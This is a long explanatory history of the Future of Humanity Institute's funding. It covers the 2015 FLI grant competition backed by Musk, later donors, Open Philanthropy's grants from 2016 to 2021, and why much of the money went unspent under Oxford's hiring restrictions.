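FLI opened the competition on 22 January 2015 with about $6 million of Musk's money. It offered project grants to individuals and small teams, and centre grants to new centres for policy and forecasting. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) lists deadlines of 1 March for first proposals and 17 May for full proposals from invited applicants. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel then ranked them. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 received grants.

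Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after its staff read the first proposals and concluded that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) would have to turn down good ones. Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and now head of the AI company Anthropic, sat on the review panel. Open Philanthropy reports that Musk's share was capped at $6 million from the outset, so he provided about five-sixths of the money available. FLI announced awards of about $7 million in July, though its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the total at $6.5 million.

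Neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy describes Musk as having any part in choosing the winners. But some of the people who ran the competition were close to FHI. Daniel Dewey, whose FHI fellowship Alexander Tamas had paid for, was "highly involved" in helping FLI administer it, according to Open Philanthropy's later review. Such ties were hard to avoid in so small a field, and the outside reviewers were some protection against favouritism. Open Philanthropy, which had seen the proposals and the panel's reports, thought the panel had favoured neither mainstream academics nor people already working on AI safety.

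### What FHI won

Bostrom won the only centre grant, for $1.5 million. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* shows that it was also the largest award of the round. Owain Evans, an FHI researcher, won a project grant of $227,212. Sandberg puts the total for FHI's researchers at $1.8 million, about $70,000 more than these two grants combined. The difference may be the grant to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who later led FHI's Research Scholars Programme. By Sandberg's figure, FHI's researchers won more than a quarter of the round's money.

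The institute itself received less than the full $1.5 million, because Bostrom's centre was a joint project with CSER. FLI discouraged winners of project grants from passing money on to other institutions but allowed centres to do so, according to its *Grants FAQ*. The published accounts do not show how Oxford and Cambridge divided the money.

Even so, the grant was large for FHI. Oxford valued it at £1 million, or about £330,000 a year if it ran for the full three years. FHI's whole budget in 2014 had been about £700,000. At FHI's cost per researcher at the time, £330,000 would pay for four to six researchers, before deducting Cambridge's share. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make FHI the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

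The timing may have mattered as much as the amount. The project that paid Bostrom's salary was due to end in August 2015. FLI's grants began on 1 September, and the European Research Council's followed in October. Within about five weeks, FHI had replaced the expiring grant with two others on subjects Bostrom had chosen.

### The Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre

Bostrom proposed a centre that would develop AI policies for governments and companies to adopt. He argued that policy for earlier technologies, such as nuclear fission, had often come after the invention, and that waiting that long would be too late for superintelligence. Some safety strategies might take decades to put in place, so he argued that work on them had to begin before anyone could build a superintelligence.

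In practice, the centre was a way to fund a wide range of FHI's work on AI. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) lists its early results. Bostrom wrote a paper on whether AI developers should publish their research openly, and Toby Ord drafted one on the lessons of the atomic bomb. Stuart Armstrong and others wrote a technical paper on how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to resist interruption. Staff also spent several weeks on technology forecasting, including the future of blockchain. Sandberg drafted a research agenda on information hazards, a subject that FHI also reported to the European Research Council.

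The most lasting result was a group on the global politics of AI. Carrick Flynn set it up with Allan Dafoe, then a professor at Yale, and both were new to FHI. Dafoe joined the institute in 2017 and the work became the Governance of AI Program, which grew into FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 as an independent organisation.

The proposal had promised to formulate and test policies, but in 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher on the programme, told FLI that the team did not yet have sufficiently robust recommendations for the near term because so much about the problem was uncertain. Even so, a research group that lasted was probably worth more than early recommendations would have been.

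It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the grant. Open Philanthropy reviewed the competition after a year and a half and thought that at least some of the six policy and strategy projects might well have gone ahead anyway, but it didn't name them and had little confidence in this judgment. Bostrom would surely have kept studying AI, but with fewer colleagues, because the Martin School's money was ending.

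### The smaller awards

Evans studied how a machine could learn what people value from their behaviour. Existing methods assumed that people act in their own best interests. If a student put off an essay until the last night, such a method might infer that the student likes writing essays at night. Evans and his co-authors built models that allowed for procrastination, false beliefs and short-sighted planning. The models' inferences were similar overall to those of hundreds of people who had read about the same behaviour. Evans also used the grant to write an online textbook.

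*AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar 2016) lists Evans's job title at the time as FHI-Amlin Postdoctoral Research Fellow. The title alone does not show that the insurer's money was paying part of his salary, but if it was, less of the Amlin grant was spent on insurance work than its purpose suggests.

Cotton-Barratt proposed to model how the field should divide its effort between safety problems already visible and those that might be decades away. His argument for near-term work was that researchers can return to distant problems later, with more people, but have only one chance at the urgent ones.

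FLI gave Evans another $225,000 for a project that ran from 2018 to 2021, according to Evans (2020). Future of Life Institute's *Factored Cognition* describes the subject as helping a human overseer keep up with a much more capable machine. Musk may well have paid for this too, because in 2015 FLI had set aside the remaining $4 million of its Musk-funded programme for later rounds. The grant would bring FHI's total from FLI to just over $2 million.

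### How restricted was the money?

All these awards were restricted to work on AI, so FHI could not have spent the money on pandemics or population ethics. The limits within AI were loose, as the centre's list of papers shows. Recipients had to report their progress annually.

Musk required FLI to spend his money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, so FLI issued its multi-year awards as a series of one-year grants. Recipients told Open Philanthropy that this made it harder to plan appointments and to get their universities to approve them. It also fitted poorly with Oxford's rule against budgeting for pledges. Bostrom could plan a three-year centre, but he probably had only one year's cash at a time to show the Faculty.

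FLI also limited overheads to 15%. If the limit applied to direct costs, the university could receive at most £6,750 a year for a researcher who cost £45,000, compared with £11,250 from the European Commission. This benefited FHI because more of each dollar went to research. The university had less reason to like it, although it often accepted similarly low overheads on philanthropically funded posts.

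### Was FHI "Musk-backed"?

FLI accurately called its own grant programme "Musk-backed" in 2015. Journalists later applied the label to FHI and Bostrom, where its accuracy is more doubtful.

There is no good evidence that Musk also gave to FHI directly. The headline of Oxford's 2015 announcement describes Musk as funding the university's research, but according to the text below it, the grant came from FLI, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Ough calls Musk a donor to FHI, then describes his donation as the first major funding for AI safety, which must mean the $10 million. Sandberg lists the FLI awards and no separate gift from Musk, but he does not name the individuals who gave before 2016, so a smaller direct gift is possible.

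The $1.8 million was about £1.2 million at the exchange rate Oxford used, and part came from Open Philanthropy and part was for Cambridge. The Martin School gave £2.5 million over the years, and Open Philanthropy later awarded up to £14.9 million. Musk was never FHI's main funder, except perhaps briefly after September 2015, and even then the European grant was of similar size.

Musk gave his $10 million to FLI, whose reviewers chose FHI from hundreds of applicants, so "Musk-backed" is also misleading if it suggests that he picked Bostrom out and stood behind him. Musk did admire Bostrom's book, and FLI could not have held the competition without his money. The association outlasted the grants, and Ough writes that Musk's enthusiasm later became a risk to FHI's reputation.

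### Other individuals

Private individuals had supported FHI in smaller amounts since its early years. They gave £760,000 before 2016, an average of about £70,000 a year, which is enough for one researcher. Donors gave about £231,000 in 2008–09, so if all of that came from individuals, almost a third of the total arrived in that year.

This also helps explain why Sandberg's percentages for 2005–2016 add up without the European Union or FLI. He seems to have calculated them only from the Martin School's £2.5 million, Amlin's £0.9 million and the individuals' £760,000. These total about £4.2 million, and their shares are roughly the 60, 20 and 20 per cent he gives.

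Alexander Tamas is the only one of these early donors whose gift has a clear purpose. Sandberg mentions an Alexander Tamas Initiative on Artificial Intelligence Safety, a forerunner of the FLI-funded centre, but gives no amount. Tamas may also have been the unnamed donor who gave £225,000 to the future technology programme, because the amounts are similar. A three-year post like the Tamas fellowship cost FHI £231,000, including travel and support.

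Whatever the amount, Tamas helped FHI start early on AI safety. Dewey joined in 2012 as one of its first two technical AI safety researchers, three years before Musk's donation. FHI had an advantage in the 2015 competition because it already had people who had spent years on the subject.

By the later 2010s, a significant number of members of the public were also contacting the university to donate small sums to FHI. Sandberg gives no total and treats the gifts mainly as a sign that people liked the research. The gifts were also useful because Oxford could treat such small sums as unrestricted.

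### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded FLI and occasionally visited FHI's offices. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for him and a few other donors to make. In its two 2019 rounds, the fund recommended money for CSER but none for FHI, which had recently won its largest award from Open Philanthropy. The fund's recommendations for FHI came over the next two years.

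| Round | Purpose | Amount | Paid to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2020 | Research Scholars Programme at FHI | $248,000 | University of Oxford |
| First half of 2021 | Collaboration between BERI and FHI | $495,000 | BERI |
| First half of 2021 | Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI | $270,000 | BERI |

BERI is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that supports university research groups. The fund's support for FHI is sometimes given as nearly $250,000, a figure that comes from the first row. The total is just over $1 million if it includes the money that went to BERI for FHI's work.

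The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of recommendations names Tallinn as the source of $761,000 of this money. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was to give $34,000, and the remaining $218,000 came from a source the list identifies only as "SAF". The fund labelled all of it general support for the programme or collaboration in question, so FHI could not spend it freely.

In 2020 the money was to go to Oxford, but in 2021, after the Faculty had begun to freeze FHI's fundraising and hiring, all of it was to go to BERI. No reason is listed, but a donor who wanted FHI to be able to spend the money soon had good reason to avoid the university. In the second half of 2021 the fund recommended another $591,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and that money went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity outside the university.

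### Sam Bankman-Fried

The last large fortune that seemed likely to help FHI was Sam Bankman-Fried's. He had made billions from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and planned to give much of it to work on humanity's long-term future. By June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to its 2017 size. That summer, Ough writes, people from FHI and its neighbours in Trajan House, their shared Oxford office building, were travelling back and forth to the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was based. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, remembers the mood as "pretty buoyant". Ord was apparently one of the few reluctant to get involved.

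FTX collapsed that autumn, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had defrauded his customers. Neither Ough nor Sandberg mentions any grant to FHI from Bankman-Fried or his foundation, the FTX Future Fund. Individual researchers may have received money for their own projects, and a history of the institute could easily leave that money out.

It is also unclear how much the money could have helped. FHI was short of staff in 2022 because the Faculty was restricting its hiring, and it still had Open Philanthropy money that it could not spend. A new billionaire donor could have helped mainly by paying for work outside Oxford or for the institute to leave. The scandal damaged FHI along with Bankman-Fried's other allies, although no grant from him to FHI is known.

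## What did Open Philanthropy fund, and on what terms?

Open Philanthropy first paid for FHI's research indirectly, by adding to Elon Musk's funding for the 2015 competition. Between September 2016 and November 2021 it made eight awards to the institute itself, with a published total value of $20.4 million. The next largest funder, the Martin School, gave £2.5 million over about nine years.

Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible grants and recommend the ones they favour. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy therefore usually writes that it "recommended" a grant. Good Ventures used "awarded" for the 2017 grant, and there is no sign that it turned down any of the eight grants to the Future of Humanity Institute in Open Philanthropy's grants database. According to the Oxford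 Martin School, Good Ventures ran Open Philanthropy until Open Philanthropy became independent in 2017.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Hiring Piers Millett to work on biosecurity | $115,652 |
| March 2017 | General support | $1,995,425 |
| July 2018 | AI risk, biosecurity and broad strategy | $12,250,810 |
| February 2020 | Doctoral posts | $939,263 |
| May 2020 | Research Scholars Programme | $1,586,224 |
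| 2021 | Research Scholars Programme and similar early-career schemes | $3,121,861 |
| August 2021 | Survey of economists | $30,000 |
| November 2021 | Administration and operations | $400,000 |
| **Total** | | **$20,439,235** |

The 2018 award makes up 60% of the total, but Open Philanthropy explained its thinking most fully when it made the much smaller 2017 grant.

### A million pounds for the reserves

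In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452 in general support. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017), the institute was then taking in and spending about £1 million a year. FHI planned to add £1 million of the grant to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the other £620,000 on new junior staff. With the larger reserves, FHI could operate without other income for about sixteen months, up from about four.

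Four months' spending in hand was more than the seven weeks' FHI had in April 2014, but funders often take longer than four months to decide on an application. Even FLI's competition took more than five months from opening to awards.

Suppose FHI finds a researcher in January whom it wants to employ for two years, but will not hear until July whether it has won the grant to pay for the post. With small reserves, it must either wait or make the offer conditional on the grant, and it may lose the candidate in the meantime. Large reserves let it make a firm offer, because they can cover the salary if the application fails. If the grant comes through, the reserves remain available to back the next offer. At FHI's 2014 costs, a two-year post came to about £154,000 including travel and support, so £327,000 could guarantee two such offers and £1.327 million could guarantee eight.

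FHI had already used its small reserves to pay researchers between grants, but it could not safely promise to do so in advance. Without that promise, someone with six months left on a contract will start looking for other jobs, and may leave even if the new grant arrives in time. Open Philanthropy had both the payments and the promises in mind, and thought FHI could do much less of either with £327,000.

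Holding money in reserve meant not spending it on research. At 2014 costs, £1 million would have paid for one researcher for thirteen years. The reserves were probably still a good use of the money, since FHI had already missed good applicants for lack of funds. But they could not speed up an appointment, because the Faculty still controlled hiring.

### The case for FHI and the doubts about it

Nick Beckstead, a former research fellow at FHI, investigated the grant for Open Philanthropy. Much of his case rested on Bostrom, whom he considered a particularly original thinker about AI, global catastrophes and technology strategy. He thought *Superintelligence* was FHI's most significant work so far and the best strategic analysis of the risks from advanced AI. One of the main benefits he hoped for was more work from Bostrom.

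Beckstead also admired the breadth and philosophical sophistication of FHI's other researchers. Open Philanthropy wanted to help grow effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and the researchers' values fitted the movement's. FHI was collaborating on technical safety research with Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer. It was also "shovel-ready", able to use new money straight away. Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about AI, though in 2017 there were few groups to compare.

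Open Philanthropy had already paid to fill only one gap, in biosecurity. In September 2016 it gave FHI £88,922 to hire Piers Millett, which would have covered little more than a year at FHI's 2014 costs. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute — Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2017) that it regarded this money as part of the general support grant, which came later for "logistical reasons". The database lists the two amounts separately, so the total above probably does not count the £88,922 twice.

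Open Philanthropy also published its doubts. FHI's junior researchers seemed to Open Philanthropy to work without much attention from anyone like a principal investigator, the senior scientist who directs a research team. It accepted that independence might have benefits, but thought the researchers might choose better projects or carry them out better with more guidance.

Open Philanthropy also attributed a substantial fraction of FHI's most important work to Bostrom. His own research was already funded, and he gave junior staff relatively little guidance, so the benefit of extra money might grow much more slowly than the amount. For example, if Bostrom produces half of an institute's value and ten colleagues produce the other half, hiring ten equally good colleagues nearly doubles the staff but raises the total value by only 50%. Without guidance, the new staff will add less than that.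 Open Philanthropy understood that Bostrom had chosen to divide his time this way and did not think the choice unreasonable.

Open Philanthropy's other two doubts were about expertise. FHI had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy. Its technical skill in machine learning and biotechnology was somewhat limited, which could reduce its credibility with specialists or lead it to miss important points. Open Philanthropy hoped that Millett and FHI's recent recruits from machine learning would help.

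The spending plan fit poorly with these doubts, because FHI was going to spend £620,000 on more junior staff when Open Philanthropy thought its junior staff were already getting too little guidance. It is also unclear how the grant would increase Bostrom's output. It might have spared him some fundraising, but he was already largely free to choose his own work. The case for the reserves was stronger, because gaps between grants were a problem for FHI regardless of who did its best research.

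Unlike the European Commission, Open Philanthropy did not require FHI to produce particular papers or reports. It listed six questions for its own follow-up, including whom FHI had hired and what they had produced, whether the reserves had been useful, and whether FHI had won other grants. When Open Philanthropy described its next major award, it did not answer these questions publicly, except to mention that its earlier money had helped fund part of the Governance of AI Program. FHI's staff reviewed the 2017 assessment before publication, so Open Philanthropy may have been franker in private.

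### The 2018 award

In July 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a series of awards totaling up to £13,428,434 over three years, or about £4.5 million a year, more than four times what FHI was spending in 2017. The university announced the money in October as a donation of up to £13.3 million, the largest in the Faculty's history. Bostrom described the donation as support for humanity's wisdom, which he saw as lagging behind its technology.

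The university's £13.3 million and the £13.4 million in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* are figures for the same award at different dates. Open Philanthropy revised its published figures in November 2018, June 2019, September 2019, December 2020 and January 2021. Good Ventures kept the September 2019 version, in which the maximum is £13,328,434, so Open Philanthropy must have added the difference in one of the last two revisions.

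FHI was to receive £6 million up front. The remaining £7.4 million depended on what Open Philanthropy called "successful hiring", a phrase it did not define publicly. In the Oxford Martin School's version of the announcement, the further funds were "earmarked for the recruitment of staff", while on the university's central news page they were "contingent on hiring". The second description is more accurate because FHI would receive the money only if it met the hiring condition, whereas "earmarked" implies that it already had the money and had to spend it on recruitment.

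The condition was a sensible precaution for Open Philanthropy, because FHI was planning to grow very quickly in fields with few trained people. Sandberg recalls that many applicants for its jobs seemed too focused on narrow topics. If FHI could not find enough good researchers, Open Philanthropy could keep the rest of the money for something else. The arrangement also suited FHI, which could plan to recruit widely without raising money for each post. Because £6 million came first, FHI did not have to ask Oxford to issue its first contracts on the basis of a pledge.

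But the condition also made FHI's largest source of income depend on the Faculty. If the Faculty was slow to appoint people, FHI would lose money as well as staff.

The award covered work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, which is FHI's term for the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects. The largest parts were for three teams:

- **The Research Scholars Programme**, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which gave promising young researchers two years at FHI to learn and to try out ideas. The award covered its costs until 2021.
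- **The biosecurity team**, which needed to keep its researchers and attract others.
- **The Governance of AI Program**, led by Allan Dafoe, which had the same need.

The university also announced full funding for up to eight graduate students.

This plan partly addressed the doubts of 2017. Cotton-Barratt and Dafoe could guide junior researchers when Bostrom did not, and larger specialist teams would reduce FHI's reliance on one person's work. The money for AI governance and biosecurity would strengthen FHI in areas where Open Philanthropy had found it short of expertise. Beckstead investigated this award too, so he presumably remembered his own reservations. However, Open Philanthropy has not published its reasons for choosing these teams, and FHI may have proposed all three for its own reasons.

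Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy's support as "generous and unrestricted". The 2017 grant, about a tenth of the total, was unrestricted, but nearly all the rest was restricted to named fields, programmes or posts. The description is still understandable, because the fields in the 2018 award covered most of what FHI wanted to study, and "macrostrategy" is broad enough to include almost any question about the long-term future. Open Philanthropy's terms must also have felt much looser than those of Amlin, which funded research on insurance models.

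### The grants of 2020 and 2021

From 2020, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support decided on the main renewals. The first, in February 2020, was for doctoral (DPhil) positions. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* explains the grant in one sentence, saying that the organisation saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups and that the committee's "aggregated judgments" had set the amount. Open Philanthropy revised that amount in October 2020 without publishing the original figure.

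Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Research Scholars Programme* consisted of two grants, made in May 2020 and totalling £1,298,023, to hire future scholars. The 2018 award already covered the programme until 2021, but FHI probably needed new money this early because scholars stayed for two years, so anyone who started in late 2020 would need a salary until 2022.

The third and largest renewal came in 2021, when Open Philanthropy recommended $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's early-career programmes, with the money to go through the university. By then the Faculty had frozen most of FHI's hiring, so FHI would need the Faculty's permission to use much of the grant as intended.

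The 2017 assessment is the only detailed public argument for over $20 million of funding. Most of the later money went to a larger institute with new programmes, for which a fresh assessment would have been useful. The committee may well have made one in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether Open Philanthropy thought FHI's junior researchers were getting better guidance by 2021, when it was paying for many more of them.

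The last two grants were smaller. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $30,000 to FHI in August 2021 for a survey that would ask economists how likely global growth was to increase significantly, a question relevant to predicting the effects of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy sent the other grant, $400,000 for administrative and operational costs, through a charity outside the university. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support*, a copy of the funder's record, dates it to November 2021.

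### Announced, committed, paid and spent

The $20.4 million excludes grants that Open Philanthropy made to other organisations partly for FHI's benefit. The largest was £1.5 million ($1,835,390) for an Oxford office that FHI shared with several other groups. Good Ventures' *Effective Ventures Foundation — Office Space* dates this grant to December 2022. Open Philanthropy had also given $776,271 towards a new shared office. It gave $450,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI, and $77,000 for a research assistant to Jonas Sandbrink, an FHI biosecurity researcher. These grants total $3.1 million, but not all of it should count as FHI funding, since other organisations also used the offices.

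A bigger difficulty is that the size of a grant can mean the amount announced, committed, paid or spent. Suppose a funder announces £150,000 for a two-year post if FHI can fill it. Once FHI finds someone, the funder commits the full £150,000 and pays £75,000 for the first year. If the researcher leaves after four months, FHI may have spent only £25,000. The size of the grant could then correctly be given as £150,000, £75,000 or £25,000.

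For the 2018 award, only the first two are public.

| Meaning | What it counts | The 2018 award |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The most FHI could receive if it met every condition | Up to £13,428,434 |
| Committed | What Open Philanthropy had firmly promised | $12,250,810 |
| Paid | What had reached Oxford | No published figure |
| Spent | What FHI had used | No published figure |

The maximum is given in pounds and the amount committed in dollars. In its other grants to FHI, Open Philanthropy converted pounds at between $1.22 and $1.30. At those rates, it had committed between £9.4 million and £10 million by the last revision, in January 2021, which was at least £3.4 million less than the maximum.

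According to the revisions, Open Philanthropy had committed $12.07 million by September 2019, well over the £6 million it had promised up front, so FHI had probably met many of the hiring conditions in little more than a year. The total rose by only $184,000 after that.

The total of $20.4 million uses the committed amount for 2018, and would be about $25 million with the announced maximum. Sandberg mentions only the two major grants, which he puts at £1.6 million and £13.3 million, or $18–19 million together. He uses the maximum for 2018, which is more than Open Philanthropy promised, but leaves out about $6 million in later grants. These differences largely cancel out, so his figures seem to agree with the database better than they do.

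The amount that reached Oxford is harder to establish. Even the £6 million, which the university called an "up-front commitment", may not have arrived in one payment. The best evidence on spending is Sandberg's statement that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent, but he does not say how much.

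## What did the money buy, and why was much of it never spent?

FHI spent most of its money on people, so headcount is the simplest measure of what it bought. The institute grew from a director and three salaried researchers to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. By June 2022 it had shrunk back to its 2017 size, according to Ough (2025) in *The Misfit Prodigy*.

| Date | Salaried staff | Money |
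|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Bostrom and three researchers | About £200,000 a year from the Martin School, plus European and private money |
| April 2014 | 12 | Budget of about £700,000 a year |
| Early 2017 | Perhaps 17 | Spending of about £1 million a year |
| Late 2019 | Around 40 | Up to £4.5 million a year from Open Philanthropy's 2018 award |
| June 2022 | Same as in 2017 | No published figure |

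The 2017 headcount is an estimate based on FHI's 2014 budget, which came to about £58,000 per member of staff. At that rate, £1 million would pay for 17 people. If that is roughly right, FHI's staff more than doubled in two or three years and then fell by more than half just as quickly.

Even at its peak, FHI probably could not spend money as fast as Open Philanthropy was offering it. At the 2014 cost of £77,000 per person, including travel and support, 40 people would cost £3.1 million a year. Pay had risen since then and FHI was also funding students, but the 2018 award alone was worth up to £4.5 million a year. The office was also full, and Sandberg remembers desks in "every conceivable space" and research meetings with standing room only. FHI would probably have needed more than three years to spend the award even if the Faculty had never restricted its hiring.

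### What the growth added

The Governance of AI Program studied how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and became FHI's largest team. Good Ventures lists a further gift of £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford for Allan Dafoe's work at FHI on the global politics of AI. This gift is not among the eight awards to FHI because the university was the named recipient. Including it would bring Open Philanthropy's total to about $20.9 million.

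The biosecurity team worked on pandemics, including ones people might cause. In early 2020 it warned colleagues to prepare to work from home, and it later studied what Covid-19 implied for laboratory safety.

The Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to find out what they were good at. Two of these researchers worked with Owain Evans on a test of how truthfully AI systems answer questions. Ough says major developers still use the test. The doctoral scholarships, which began in 2018, went to Oxford students in fields ranging from law to zoology.

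Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its work was of low quality and might even have been harmful. She objects to studying AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks, because the same institutions and incentives may be behind several of them. FHI usually answered that such underlying causes are worth studying, but that a small institute is unlikely to get quick results from them. This dispute is mostly about method and doesn't settle whether FHI used its money well by its own standards. The truthfulness test suggests that it sometimes did.

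### Short contracts on university pay

FHI's funding was for fixed terms, and so were most of its jobs. The two- and three-year contracts let FHI take chances on unusual people. Sandberg thinks that, as a welcome side effect, they selected for people who loved the work and put off "careerists".

The short contracts must also have put off people who loved the work but could not take the risk. An established academic with a permanent post and young children, for example, has good reason to refuse a two-year contract. The model was therefore better suited to trying out junior researchers than to recruiting experienced people who could supervise them. A lack of guidance for junior staff was one of Open Philanthropy's main worries in 2017.

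Short contracts also made FHI depend on constant hiring. With 40 people on contracts of two or three years, between 13 and 20 contracts would end each year. If FHI renewed 30% of them, roughly its usual rate, it would have to fill 9 to 14 posts a year to stay the same size. Long-serving researchers such as Sandberg and Toby Ord made the real turnover somewhat lower. At 9 to 14 departures a year, a hiring freeze that began in late 2020 would have reduced 40 staff to between 19 and 26 by June 2022 without the Faculty dismissing anyone. The departure of the AI governance team in 2021 could account for the rest of the fall.

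Donors could pay for more people but not for higher salaries, since every post had to fit Oxford's pay scale. Bostrom told Ough about a Yale law graduate who started as an unpaid intern doing office chores such as refilling the coffee machine. He later became a junior administrator, on a salary Bostrom described as "next to nothing, because of university salary rules". The graduate was evidently Carrick Flynn, who went on to help set up the AI governance group. FHI was lucky to get him, and could hardly have counted on finding others who would turn down a law firm's salary for that job.

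Formal qualifications were another obstacle. Sandberg writes that FHI could not hire people without a conventional academic background, typically a research post at an elite university. He says this sometimes prevented it from hiring people from under-represented groups.

Operations staff bore much of the strain. Bostrom recalls that Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles, worked 21 or 22 hours a day for weeks. When she left in June 2022, the Faculty sent a part-time administrator who worked only a fraction of her hours. Open Philanthropy's $400,000 for administration had come only in November 2021, when FHI was already shrinking.

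### How an award goes unspent

Part of the 2018 award depended on FHI hiring successfully, and FHI could not hire anyone without the Faculty. Sandberg blames the unspent money first on the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring, and then on the freezes it imposed.

The first of these causes alone could have left a lot of money unspent. If FHI had money for ten new posts in a year but the Faculty's staff had time to process only six appointments, the other four salaries would stay in the account or with the funder. The next year FHI would still have those four posts to fill, as well as the posts of everyone whose contract had ended. More money would not help unless some of it paid for administrators in the office where the delays occurred.

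Infrastructure charges on FHI's own posts could in principle have paid for several administrators. In 2014 a philanthropically funded post usually carried a charge of £8,000 a year, which would come to £240,000 a year for 30 posts. But the charge also had to cover other costs, and there is no public record of how much of it reached the Faculty. It is therefore hard to tell whether the Faculty lacked the money to process more appointments or did not want to.

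The best-known measure of the delays is "the Oxford", a joke unit equal to the 308 emails FHI needed to get one small, already approved grant into its account. At five minutes an email, that is nearly 26 hours, or more than three working days. For a grant of a few thousand pounds, the staff time could cost a good part of what the grant was worth.

The story may not be typical, since the grant was unusual enough to have a unit named after it. Sandberg also does not say how many of the emails resulted from mistakes or missing paperwork on FHI's side. Still, it shows that FHI could have a grant approved and be far from able to spend it. A former member of Bostrom's team told Ough that slow hiring also once lost FHI a recruit.

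The Covid-19 forecasting project is an example of delay during an emergency. In the first wave of the pandemic, Jan Kulveit and others at FHI provided analysis for officials from several governments, and their forecasts reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit then wanted to make medium-range global forecasts that could warn of a second wave, but the university could not readily accept the grant a philanthropic funder had offered.

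Kulveit blames a mismatch between the speed of the crisis and the speed at which universities process grants, and he feared the same would happen with other risks FHI studied. Some of FHI's staff believe that such delays led to deaths. That is possible, but it would have required accurate forecasts and governments that acted on them in time. The project is better evidence that FHI could have a team and a willing funder and still be unable to expand work that would soon be out of date.

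### How much was left?

Nobody has published the unspent sum. An online estimate that FHI had at least £10 million in the bank in 2020 is probably too high. It is an inference from Sandberg's statement that a large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent, not a figure from FHI's accounts.

A rough calculation gives a lower figure. By the start of 2021, Open Philanthropy had committed at most about £10 million of the 2018 award. Its two grants of 2020 added about £2 million, and FHI may still have had the £1.3 million in reserves that it planned in 2017, for a total of at most £13.3 million. If FHI averaged 30 staff from July 2018 to December 2020, at a cost of £77,000 each a year, it would have spent £5.8 million. The European Research Council's grant might have covered nearly £1 million of that spending, so about £8.5 million would have been left unspent.

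The true balance was probably smaller, because costs had risen since 2014 and Open Philanthropy may not yet have paid everything it had committed. The £10 million estimate is more plausible if it includes money that Open Philanthropy never paid out, since the maximum award was at least £3.4 million more than the sum committed.

Part of the £8.5 million would already have been committed to salaries. Oxford did not let FHI budget for money that a funder had only pledged, so it was safest to have a researcher's whole salary in hand before offering a contract. If 40 people had an average of one year left on their contracts, FHI had already promised them about £3 million. The remaining £5 million or so would still have covered five years' spending at the 2017 rate.

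FHI's staff were paid until it closed in 2024, so the final balance may have been much lower. But Open Philanthropy awarded another $3.1 million for early-career researchers in 2021, when the freeze had stopped FHI from taking on new scholars, so some of that money probably went unspent too.

In 2021 Dafoe's AI governance team left Oxford, and that August Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. Both the team and the programme were among the main beneficiaries of the 2018 award, so the money would be harder to spend even if the Faculty relented. Sandberg remembers Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted, so FHI may have been free to spend their share on other research, but it had fewer people left to do it.

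Neither the university nor Open Philanthropy appears to have announced what happened to the balance. Open Philanthropy could keep anything it had not paid. The Faculty could not freely move money Oxford had already received for FHI's work to other philosophy posts, so the university may have returned it or agreed a new use with the funder.

### FHI's own management

Some of the limits on FHI's growth were internal. Sandberg writes that FHI put little weight on structure, planning and hierarchy, and held very few organisational meetings. This worked when the institute was small and everyone could know what everyone else was doing, but the number of pairs of colleagues rises from six among four people to 780 among 40. FHI also let staff set up subgroups with wide autonomy, which made it easier to start new work but harder for anyone to keep track of it all. Sandberg concedes that FHI needed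 to replace its informal structure as it grew, but "somewhat failed" to do so.

Bostrom was hard to reach. He usually arrived in the afternoon and worked into the night, and his colleagues were reluctant to interrupt him. Singh, who was at times his executive assistant, told Ough that she knocked on his door only seven or eight times in five years. The lack of interruptions protected the research that Open Philanthropy most admired, but a larger institute needed more of his attention.

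Staff foresaw some of the problems. In 2019 they listed threats to FHI's survival in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some form of administrative trouble, and some predicted a hiring freeze. Another suggestion, that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents where it could have little influence, received ten votes, compared with 15 for the most popular suggestion.

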